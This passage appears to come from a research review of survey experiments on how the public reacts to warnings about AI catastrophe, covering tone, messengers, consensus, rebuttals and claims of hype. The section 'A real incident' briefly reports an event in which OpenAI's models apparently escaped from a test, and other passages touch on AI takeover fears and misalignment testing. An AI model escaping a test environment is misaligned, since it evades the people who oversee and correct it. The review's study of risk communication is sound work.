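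The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article gave existential risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating, so the article shifted opinion at both ends of the scale.

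Readers also found the fear article less credible, and Roniger's analysis suggests that this held back its effect:

change in perceived risk = increase through fear − decrease through lower credibility

If fear adds 0.6 points to the average rating and lower credibility subtracts 0.2, the net effect is 0.4 points. A campaigner who looks only at perceived risk will therefore prefer the frightening article and miss the loss of credibility. That loss may matter more when the same writer issues a second warning, because readers may remember that they found the first one hard to believe. Roniger asked about the article's credibility, not the writer's, and tested only one warning, so her results can't show whether the loss lasts.

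The best tone also depended on the outcome. All three articles raised support for a federal AI agency modelled on the one that approves drugs. Average support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. People who felt more fear were more likely to support regulation. Readers of the hope article felt less fear, but they were more confident that regulation would work and found their article more credible, which may have compensated. The fear article had the largest effect on support for a pause. The fear and hope articles both slightly increased people's intentions to read and talk about AI risk.

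The evidence that fear and credibility explain the differences between the groups is weaker than the evidence for the differences themselves. Roniger randomly assigned the articles, but not how frightened people felt or how credible they found an article. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous would probably find any warning more frightening and more credible, and would give a higher risk rating anyway. Some of the apparent influence of fear and credibility may therefore come from opinions people already held.

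Another weakness is that each tone had only one article, so some other property of the articles could explain the results, a possibility that a reader from the Existential Risk Observatory raised. The hope article described ways to reduce the risk, so its readers got different facts as well as a different tone. If the fear article included one implausible example, that alone might have made it less credible. Recruiting more respondents would only give a more precise estimate of the effect of the same article. Researchers would need perhaps ten articles in each tone, written by different people, to find out whether frightening articles are generally less credible.

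Roniger advises caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. Her most reliable finding is probably that all three articles raised support for regulation, since this does not depend on why the articles differ.

### Individual victims and longer descriptions

People sometimes give more to charity when they read about one identifiable victim than when they read statistics about thousands, although studies have not found this consistently. An experiment with 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia applied the idea to AI. Each participant read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem.

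Concern rose after every story, but it rose 0.06 points more on the study's scale after those about a single victim (p = 0.016). The p-value and sample size imply that this difference is at most about 0.11 standard deviations, so the choice of victim matters less than whether people read a warning at all. Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. As in Roniger's analysis, perceived vividness was not randomly assigned, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

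The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was also the only hypothetical story, as the others came from the news. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want to warn about catastrophes that have not happened, but telling such stories may also be risky because critics can fairly point out that the victim does not exist.

More detail does not necessarily make a warning more effective. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 200 participants saw a one-sentence definition of each of the 16 problems, while 203 saw the same definition with a longer description and examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on a 0-to-4 scale with the longer text, but the difference was not statistically significant. Travis M. concludes that extra information "made no difference", perhaps because people already had stable views or were very concerned.

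That conclusion is too strong for such a small sample. Three quarters of participants had an average concern above 2, and half were above 2.63, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 if the answers follow a bell curve. That would make the difference about 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.35. The descriptions might have had no effect, or one as large as that of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines. Even the short definition of superintelligence mentioned possible harm to humanity, so both groups read a warning, and the comparison measures only the effect of the extra text.

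### Explanations that reduce fear

Some campaigners want people to worry less about an AI takeover and more about discrimination. The FrameWorks Institute, which advises nonprofits on communication, tested messages with this aim in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). It ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, so they began before ChatGPT was released.

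In each experiment, a control group read nothing, while other participants each read one of 6 to 14 short messages, mostly about bias. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher than in the control group after a message comparing AI to an echo of society's biases, and 6.5% higher when the message also mentioned the interests of powerful people. A message that AI amplifies bias lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by 4%. Two explanations of how people design, train and check AI systems lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%.

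These effects are modest, and some may be due to chance, because the institute compared 32 messages with control groups on several outcomes each. The surveys also asked about support for policies, but the published figures cover only people's understanding of AI, which doesn't necessarily lead them to support new laws.

The evidence on existential fears comes from interviews and six focus groups with 36 people in total, not from the survey experiments. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The FrameWorks Institute reports that they seemed reassured when they read that AI is a computer process without awareness or consciousness, and began to talk about AI as something people can control.

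The institute counts this as a success, but the facts don't justify the reassurance. A system can pursue a harmful aim without being conscious, and the misalignment tests that worry researchers measure models' behavior. Still, the reaction suggests that some people fear AI because they imagine it as conscious, so a critic might calm them without giving any reason to think the danger is smaller.

### A real incident

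The case that extinction is a poor message may have weakened during 2026. In July and August, the opinion research firm Engagious ran dial tests with groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to a message. The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

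For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer dismissed future risks as fearmongering afterward. The recommended script starts with current harms such as job losses, then describes the incident, and only then raises catastrophe.

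This may explain part of the gap between jobs and extinction in the earlier message test, since people already knew of job losses but had no real example of an AI system escaping control. However, Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts and published no scores. The August script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or a difference between the July and August participants, could have contributed.

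The July participants supported six proposed policies, including government safety tests and a mandatory way to shut AI down in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident affected their belief in the danger more than their support for regulation. That belief may be fragile because it rests on one incident. Engagious does not report how people react when they also hear critics blame the incident on poor security.

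## Does it matter who gives the warning?

In the closest experiment on AI, people responded almost identically to the same message from a scientist and from a news article, although they trusted scientists much more. But neither source had an obvious stake in the message. There seems to be no published experiment on how the public's response changes when the source has one, as an AI company does when it warns about AI.

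### Expertise and honesty

People may distrust a warning because they doubt the warner's skill or because they suspect her of bias. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, define skill as the ability to detect the truth and bias as a tendency to express a position regardless of the evidence. A biased warner may still be sincere, since people often believe what suits them.

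Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much each quality matters. In the earlier example, a warning from an honest expert who is right 90% of the time raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%. If the warner is honest but right only 60% of the time, the estimate rises to just 14%. Now suppose the warner is right 90% of the time when she follows the evidence, but there is a 50% chance that she would warn regardless:

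P(warning if danger) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

P(warning if no danger) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

The warning is then only 1.7 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, and the listener's estimate of the danger's probability rises to 16%. Poor expertise and doubtful honesty have nearly the same effect here, so researchers who ask only about the danger can't tell which one made people discount a warning.

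The direction of the bias matters a great deal, because a bias towards silence makes warnings rarer but no less informative. If there is a 50% chance that the warner would keep quiet regardless, the probability of a warning is 0.45 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it is not. The ratio is 9, the same as for an honest expert, so the listener's estimate still rises to 50%. This is why people tend to believe an admission against interest, a statement that harms the person who makes it.

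### Admission or advertisement?

A company that calls its own product dangerous may scare off customers and attract regulators, so its warning would be an admission against its own interest. But a product that could end civilisation must also be very powerful, so the same warning may work as an advertisement. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) includes both interpretations. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, said the warnings were "part fundraising" and probably a little ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives see them as genuine concern about AI's impact on society.

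A listener who can't decide between the two should discount the warning heavily. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that the company would warn regardless of the danger and a 25% chance that it would keep quiet regardless. Its warning then raises her estimate of the danger from 10% to only 21%.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues for the advertising interpretation but emphasizes politics over sales. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He writes that American cigarette companies responded to evidence against smoking in 1953 by asking for more research, and that other industries copied them. AI executives instead talk about catastrophes that have not happened. In March 2023, some of them called for a moratorium on new language models, but none stopped building them. European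 politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which dealt with documented problems such as discrimination. Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction made those problems look small and let companies claim that only they could control what they had built.

The timing fits his account, but it also fits sincere alarm, because ChatGPT had come out only four months before the call for a moratorium. He points out that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. He takes this as a sign of how new the AI strategy is, but it is also a reason to doubt that frightening people is good for business. His strongest point is that the executives did not stop developing AI, since making that sacrifice would have been better evidence of sincerity than an open letter. But executives who were sincerely worried might also have kept going. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that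 careful developers should build the most powerful AI before less careful ones do. That may be right, but it is also a convenient argument for a company that, according to Axios, raised $30 billion in February 2026.

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* gives the best reply to the claim that extinction warnings are marketing. It points out that most heads of large technology companies don't give such warnings. They typically promise that AI will transform the world, overwhelmingly for the better, with manageable risks. The well-documented warnings of extinction come from executives at the top three AI companies. If fear were a reliable way to sell AI, the others would probably use it too.

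This is a good argument against the claim of an industry-wide plot. It is weaker against a charge aimed at one company, especially a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals and so benefits if people think carelessness could be fatal. Obsolete traces the charge's popularity to critics on the left, but notes that the Republicans Ted Cruz and JD Vance have made versions of it.

### Whom people trust about AI

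Few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 people, conducted for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025, only 15% said they did. This was the lowest figure for any institution on the list, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it had little reason to invent such an unflattering result. However, someone who doesn't trust a company to make these decisions could still believe its report that a model misbehaved.

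Surveys about scientists come closer to separating expertise from honesty. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked a representative panel of American adults to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with statements about different groups of scientists. In February 2025, AI scientists averaged 3.65 for competence and 2.97 for trustworthiness, while scientists in general averaged 3.91 and 3.56. The gap in trustworthiness (0.59) was more than twice the gap in competence (0.26). Respondents mostly accepted that AI scientists know their subject, but were much less sure that they are honest.

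According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg survey finds public perceptions of scientists’ credibility slips*, 49% of Americans agreed a year earlier, in February 2024, that AI scientists are competent and 28% that they are trustworthy, compared with 70% and 59% for scientists in general. Only 23% thought AI scientists gave unbiased conclusions in their own field. These surveys don't distinguish professors from company employees, so they can't show how much of the distrust comes from links to industry.

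Distrust of AI scientists is not very partisan so far. Walter and colleagues combined 13 questions into an overall rating of scientists. Liberals and conservatives differed by 0.28 points in their ratings of AI scientists and by 0.85 in their ratings of scientists in general. If the gap for AI scientists stays small, a warning from an AI researcher may divide people less by party than one from a climate scientist.

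Company heads and politicians start with less public trust than scientists. In February 2025, 30% of Americans had at least a moderate amount of trust in business leaders to act in the interest of people like them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W28 Compare Perceptions of Scientists Working on Vaccines to other Scientists* (2026). The figure was 36% for elected officials, 49% for journalists and 70% for scientists.

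People rank messengers differently. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults on behalf of the Future of Life Institute about whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted, and one in five people trusted no one. But people who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. If a company's name makes a warning more convincing to them and less convincing to better-informed people, an experiment could find no average effect even though the messenger matters to both groups.

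### A scientist or a journalist

People may say they distrust a messenger and still believe the message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. About a fifth read nothing. The others read one paragraph on AI and the environment, which was either positive or negative and cited either scientists or a news article.

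The negative paragraph said that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. The positive one said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. The scientist and news versions were nearly identical except for phrases such as "according to a recent news article" and the page they linked to.

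Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the average in the control group and the effect of each paragraph, in points.

| Outcome | Control group | Negative, scientist | Negative, news | Positive, scientist | Positive, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will affect the environment positively | 8.5 | −28.4 | −30.4 | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI will affect humanity positively | 32.8 | −10.1 | −10.9 | −0.7 | +4.3 |
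| AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation | 41.7 | +7.6 | +3.3 | −2.5 | −6.0 |

The content had a large effect on beliefs about the environment, and the messenger had almost none, even though participants trusted scientists more than the news media. Before reading, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and in information from the news media at 47.

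The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome. The positive paragraph increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more when it cited scientists. This is probably a fluke, because 14 outcomes and two kinds of message make 28 comparisons between messengers, and one or two of those would be significant by chance.

The result for regulation is less clear. The negative paragraph significantly raised support when it cited a scientist but not when it cited the news. However, the 4.3-point difference between the two versions is not itself significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 11 points for that difference. The upper end is about 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the whole effect of many AI warnings, so the scientist may have had an advantage that the experiment was too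 small to detect.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the result applies to misalignment. Neither messenger stood to gain much from the claim, so the experiment provides little evidence about how readers react when they suspect self-interest. The paragraphs gave specific figures for electricity use, a familiar quantity. Readers have less information for judging a warning that future AI systems may escape control, so they may rely more on their opinion of the person giving it. News articles also often report research, so readers may have assumed that scientists had produced the figures in both versions.

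Brodeur and colleagues cite an experiment on home heating by Hafner and colleagues, which compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. It also found that the messenger didn't matter. This makes it more likely that messenger effects are often small, but heating advice, too, is very different from a warning about catastrophe.

### What people learn from a consensus

Campaigners often try to overcome distrust of a messenger by using many messengers at once. In 2023, for example, both company heads and academics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI. Orchinik and colleagues' study of climate change suggests why this might or might not work.

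In one survey experiment, 2,545 Americans imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, participants rated how likely it was that humans cause climate change, along with the skill and bias of the scientists who agreed and of those who didn't. In the control group of 847 people, each extra percentage point of consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11.

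People use a consensus to judge the scientists as well as the climate. This is reasonable, since scientists may agree because they are skilled and have found the truth, or because they share a bias. In a statistical model, changes in how people saw the scientists, mostly in how skilled they seemed, accounted for 45% of the effect of consensus on belief. The share was 40% and 9% in two further samples, so its size is very uncertain.

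Near-unanimity can even make a warning less convincing. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone in a field would warn whatever the evidence showed. Otherwise, each expert independently judges the evidence and is right 90% of the time. She asks 20 experts, and all of them warn:

P(all 20 warn if danger) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.21

P(all 20 warn if no danger) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1²⁰ ≈ 0.10

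If all 20 experts warn, her estimate of the danger rises from 10% to only 19%. Honest experts who each make mistakes would rarely all agree, so she concludes that they are probably biased. If she had asked just two experts and both had warned, her estimate would have risen to 46%. But if only 18 of the 20 warn, she can rule out a field where everyone warns regardless, and she becomes almost certain of the danger. Real experts read the same papers and make the same mistakes, so their agreement wouldn't justify near-certainty. Still, visible dissent can make the majority more believable.

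Orchinik and colleagues report that belief in climate change fell for 54% of participants when the consensus rose from 97% to 99%. This is weak evidence of the same suspicion. On average, two extra points of consensus should raise belief by only half a point, so small inconsistencies in people's answers could make belief fall for almost half of them. Belief also fell for 42% of participants when the consensus rose from 50% to 75%, a change that gives little reason for suspicion.

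Readers learn less from a list of signatures than from a consensus figure. The list leaves out everyone who refused to sign or was never asked, so a few hundred names could be most of a field or a tiny part of it. A survey of a whole field, like the one of 1,580 AI researchers that Alexander cites, shows what percentage agree and includes those who don't. When company heads and academics sign together, critics can choose which group to attack. Kayser-Bril, for example, describes the 2023 statement as an open letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, without mentioning the academics.

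It may be easier to convince people that scientists are skilled than that they are unbiased. Before the consensus questions, Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science, and others a paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias. The history paragraph raised the agreeing scientists' perceived skill by 2.1 points and belief in climate change by 2.4 points. The institutions paragraph probably raised perceived skill slightly. Neither paragraph changed perceived bias much, although the institutions paragraph was written to reduce it. This is bad news for AI researchers, because people mainly doubt their honesty.

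### A comparison for AI warnings

No published experiment appears to have changed only the messenger of a warning about AI catastrophe or misalignment. Field used warnings by different authors, and the Existential Risk Observatory used items featuring different public figures, including Elon Musk, but in both studies the content differed too. Engagious replaced the company heads in its script with a real incident, not with another messenger.

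The simplest experiment could use the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. One group would read that heads of leading AI companies had signed it, and another that computer science professors had. Both descriptions are true, so the researchers would not have to deceive anyone. A control group would read nothing. The difference in concern between the first two groups would be the effect of who gives the warning.

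The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. Brodeur and colleagues had about 430 in each, enough to detect a difference of 0.2. Participants should rate the signatories' expertise and honesty separately, and say at the end who signed the warning. If many can't remember, a result near zero may only mean that they didn't notice who signed it.

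Company heads and professors differ in both expertise and self-interest, so this comparison can't show which of those matters. To separate them, researchers could attribute a warning about misalignment either to the current head of a company's safety team or to someone who recently left that job and owns no company shares. Both would have similar knowledge, but the former employee would have less to gain from promoting the product. She might have other motives, such as a grudge or a book to sell, which is another reason to ask participants how honest they think she is.

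Researchers should also ask the questions again some weeks later. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) describes the sleeper effect, in which messages from untrustworthy sources become more credible over time because people forget where they heard them. Hovland and Weiss studied this effect in a 1951 paper. A company's warning might therefore raise less concern than a professor's at first, but about as much a month later.

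## What happens when a warning is rebutted or called hype?

In a small series of polls, just over half of the people who read an argument for AI catastrophe alongside its counterarguments thought catastrophe was less likely afterward. No published experiment seems to compare rebutting a warning about AI with accusing the person who gave it of self-interest. For other scientific claims, that accusation can damage a claim about as much as a rebuttal does.

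### Rebuttals, accusations and claims of hype

A critic can rebut the argument in a warning, for example by showing that a test was badly designed. She can attack the warning's source, as Kayser-Bril does when he calls existential risk an industry strategy. Or she can say that AI is much less capable than people think, which is a common way to debunk hype. Many critics do all three at once, but each approach should change answers to different survey questions.

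Suppose a listener puts the chance of danger at 10%, a reliable warning raises her estimate to 50%, and a critic then persuades her to disregard that warning completely. If he found a mistake in the argument, she returns to 10% and will still take the next warning seriously. If he convinced her that the company that issued it would warn whatever the evidence, she also returns to 10%, but she will ignore the company's next warning and still listen to a professor's. If he convinced her that AI is too weak to be dangerous, her estimate might fall to 2%. A warning she fully trusts multiplies her odds by 9, so it would then give odds of 9 × 2/98 = 0.18, or a probability of about 16%.

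| What the critic convinced her of | Estimate afterwards | After a new warning from the same company | After a new warning from a professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument was mistaken | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| The company would warn regardless | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| AI is too weak to be dangerous | 2% | 16% | 16% |

Answers to other survey questions should differ too. Someone who thinks AI is weak should worry less about losing her job to it and may see less need for regulation. If she instead thinks a company exaggerated to sell its product, she has no such reason to worry less about her job, and she may want the company regulated more strictly.

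*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports an experiment with news articles that gave climate contrarians undue weight. People who read the articles gave lower estimates of scientific agreement on climate change than the control group did, but the articles had no significant effect on the other outcomes, such as trust in climate scientists and support for climate policy. The effect on perceived agreement was only just significant (p = 0.046) and may be due to chance, since the experiment tested six outcomes.

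### Arguments with counterarguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the largest. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

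In some rounds, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument. One argument was that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a more capable AI "species" would dominate humans. The published list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, includes the counterargument that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them.

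Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. In the largest poll, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

A sample of 40 can support only a modest conclusion. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about 1% of the time, so the downward shift is probably not due to chance. Its size is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the share who lowered their estimate runs from about 37% to 68%. AI Impacts also changed the material between rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed to the shift.

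The evidence that the arguments alone raised people's estimates is weaker, despite the larger sample. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

Counterarguments pushed people below their starting point, which seems odd because they should at most cancel the argument. The drop could be reasonable, though one reader of the AI Impacts post called the result embarrassing for humans. Someone may worry about AI because she assumes that experts have a very strong case. If she then reads the case with its weak points listed underneath, she may learn that it is weaker than she assumed. The drop could also be a demand effect, since respondents may take a list of objections with no replies as a sign that they should be sceptical.

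The same reader proposed adding a reply to each counterargument. At the Harvard event, the audience heard Soares reply to objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, such as the idea that language models may understand human goals better because they learn from human data. Afterwards, 29 of the 89 people who answered both surveys had raised their estimate and 6 had lowered it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. This fits the idea that a reply makes an objection much less persuasive, but the audience had chosen to attend and had also heard a 13-minute talk arguing that AI is dangerous. A proper test would randomly assign people to read an argument alone, with objections, or with objections and replies.

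### Music, experts and answer formats

One of the eleven texts was a control that argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It was the third worst at raising estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but respondents rated it the third most compelling. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise.

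More charitably, respondents may have rated the claim that AI will contribute to music, which is quite convincing, rather than its relevance to extinction. Either way, asking people how compelling a message is seems a poor way to measure whether it persuades them. One respondent, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 26% to 0%.

The ranking of the arguments is mostly too noisy to use. If the pollsters divided 500 people evenly, about 45 read each text. If a text moved 20% of its readers up, the confidence interval would be about 8% to 32%.

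The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because most respondents were already more pessimistic than the experts it cited. According to the text, experts often put "substantial credence" on extinction or a similar loss of power, with 0.4% to 5% given as examples. Respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so the intended warning gave most of them a reason to lower their estimate. A text that cited a prominent expert with a much higher estimate might get a different result.

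The answer format also affected the answers. Respondents typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Button users gave much lower estimates from the start. Nathan Young, one of the pollsters, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

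Buttons that offer ranges also make the average depend on which number researchers use for each range. AI Impacts used roughly the geometric mean, so 5–25% became √(5 × 25) ≈ 11%. The ordinary midpoint is 15%, and the 4-point difference is three times the average effect of reading an argument. Researchers comparing responses to two warnings should therefore use the same format throughout.

### Objections people raise themselves

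AI Impacts chose the counterarguments in its polls, but in the survey about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, 342 Americans who disagreed with the statement explained why in their own words. The most common objection, given by 36%, was that other problems matter more. About 22% said AI was not a threat yet. Nearly 9% said humans would keep AI under control, and as many mentioned its benefits. Only 5% said AI was not capable of causing such harm, and 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

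The statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made the leading objection easy to raise. Younger people raised it more often than older people (43% versus 28%), though the researchers had not planned to compare age groups.

None of the published themes concerned the motives of the people who signed the statement. That may be because the text doesn't mention the signatories, so respondents had little reason to think about them. The charge of industry self-interest has also become much more prominent since 2023, so a new survey might well find it.

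The "not yet" objection should weaken as AI improves. AI has become far more capable since 2023, so people who held the objection then have good reason to reconsider. A critic who says that today's systems are too weak may therefore leave the public more open to later warnings than one who says that AI can never be dangerous. However, people don't always know why they disagree, and some may have rejected the statement before they picked a reason.

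### Attacking the study or the scientist

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared criticism of research with criticism of researchers. They gave 439 college students a series of science claims about unfamiliar or invented findings. In one, a Dr. Martinez said a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some students read only the claim. Others also read a criticism, for instance that his study had no control group or that the powder's maker had paid him as a consultant for over eight years.

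On a six-point scale, criticism of the study lowered support for the claim by 0.63 points on average, and a conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59. News that the scientist had fabricated data lowered it by 0.70 points if the fabrication was in the same research and by 0.79 if it was in an earlier paper. These four effects, between 0.4 and 0.6 standard deviations, did not differ significantly from one another. An accusation of self-interest therefore lowered support about as much as criticism of the study or fraud did, although it leaves open whether the study was sound.

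Attacks on the scientist's competence lowered support much less. It fell by 0.07 points when students read that his degree came from a university with low standards, and by 0.15 when they read that colleagues considered him sloppy. Neither effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under Bayes' rule, poor skill and doubtful honesty should count about equally if they make a warning equally uninformative, but the students seem to have cared mainly about honesty. This may be partly because the attacks on competence were vague, while eight years of payments is a specific fact.

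An accusation might have less effect on a warning from an AI company. The students had no earlier opinion of Dr. Martinez, whereas few Americans trust AI companies. Many readers will already have allowed for the company's interests, so a critic who points out those interests may tell them nothing new.

Critics of a warning can have vested interests too, such as an AI investor who may profit if the public dismisses it. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments, each with just over 100 people, to test whether readers consider such interests. Participants read short news articles in which a scientist made a claim and another person called it debatable. They believed the claim more when the critic worked outside the relevant field, such as a microbiologist commenting on ecology. But except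 in a sample of students, they took little notice of whether the critic had a vested interest.

If that is also true of AI, an investor's charge of hype may do as much damage as an independent expert's. The experiments cannot show how much damage criticism itself does, because every article included a critic.

### Exaggeration and humanlike language

Exaggerating may do little harm to a scientist's credibility if nobody points it out. For *The hype effect* (2025), researchers showed each of 622 people in the US one of ten video segments about AI in self-driving cars or finance. The segments differed in how strongly they exaggerated, whether they predicted good or bad outcomes, and whether the source was neutral, an international broadcaster or a scientific institution. The degree of exaggeration had limited direct effects on how credible viewers found scientists, but viewers who felt more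 anxious rated scientists, journalists and news sources as less credible.

The link with anxiety resembles Roniger's finding that readers considered a frightening article less credible. As in her study, the emotion was not randomly assigned, so it may not be the cause. The effect of hype is also hard to isolate. Showing every combination of topic, hype, outcome and source would take 36 videos, but the study used only ten, so some of these features must have varied together. With about 200 people at each level of hype, the study could also easily miss an effect smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

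A writer can also try to reduce hype by dropping language that treats software as a mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* tests this. In the main comparison, 718 people read explanations of language models or recommendation systems. One humanlike version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

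The researchers used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent as well as that it exists. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. When data on the two technologies were combined, they favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI and confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers.

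This is fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it is weaker for fear of losing control. Even among the 97 people who read about catastrophic risks, the evidence for a change in that fear was inconclusive, and the clearest change was in their view of AI's overall impact on society. The questions about control may have been too insensitive to detect a change in either comparison.

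The result may be consistent with the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups, in which some people relaxed after reading that AI has no awareness. Plain wording doesn't tell readers that their picture of AI is wrong, so someone who already imagines a conscious machine can read about "mechanisms" and go on imagining one. A hype-debunking message that openly contradicts that picture could have a larger effect.

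### What a correction leaves behind

People often keep relying on a claim after learning it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the usual test. Participants read about an event such as a warehouse fire. One group reads that badly stored flammable liquids caused it, a second reads the same claim and then a correction, and a third never sees the claim. The correction typically reduces reliance on the claim, but often not to the level of the third group.

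Suppose concern about AI averages 5.0 among people who see no warning, 5.5 among those who see one, and 5.2 among those who see it and then learn it was false. The correction removes 0.3 of the 0.5 points the warning added, so the discredited warning still leaves people more worried than if they had never seen it, even if they now trust the warner less. Continued influence could therefore hide a cry-wolf effect in an experiment that measures only concern.

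The credibility of both the original source and the source of the retraction matters. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read a fictitious news report that blamed a company for a waterworks shutdown and later withdrew the accusation. The accusation had more lasting influence when it came from a journalist than from a blogger, and less when a journalist withdrew it. The source made a difference only when participants learned who it was before reading the statement, not after.

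By that logic, people who accept a warning and learn only later that the warner stood to gain may not revise their beliefs much. The students in Barnes and colleagues' experiment did react to a conflict of interest they read about after the claim, but they gave their rating immediately and read a pointed fact about the scientist rather than a label such as "blogger". The timing and bluntness of an accusation may therefore matter as much as its content.

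An accusation against a company might also persist after someone disproves it. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) reports mixed evidence on whether retracted allegations continue to affect impressions of a person. They may have this effect only when they fit what else people know about that person. If the same holds for companies, a false charge that an AI developer staged a test could easily persist, because it fits the distrust many people already feel.

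Corrections can also reduce belief in true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, tips for spotting false or biased news, and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the US, Poland and Hong Kong. In the US, a fact-check that focused on the claim lowered accuracy ratings of false statements by 0.37 points on a four-point scale. But news coverage of misinformation lowered ratings of true statements by about 0.13 points, or 0.19 standard deviations. Results in Poland were broadly similar, while those in Hong Kong were not significant. In the US, the only country with a follow-up survey, all the effects had disappeared a week later.

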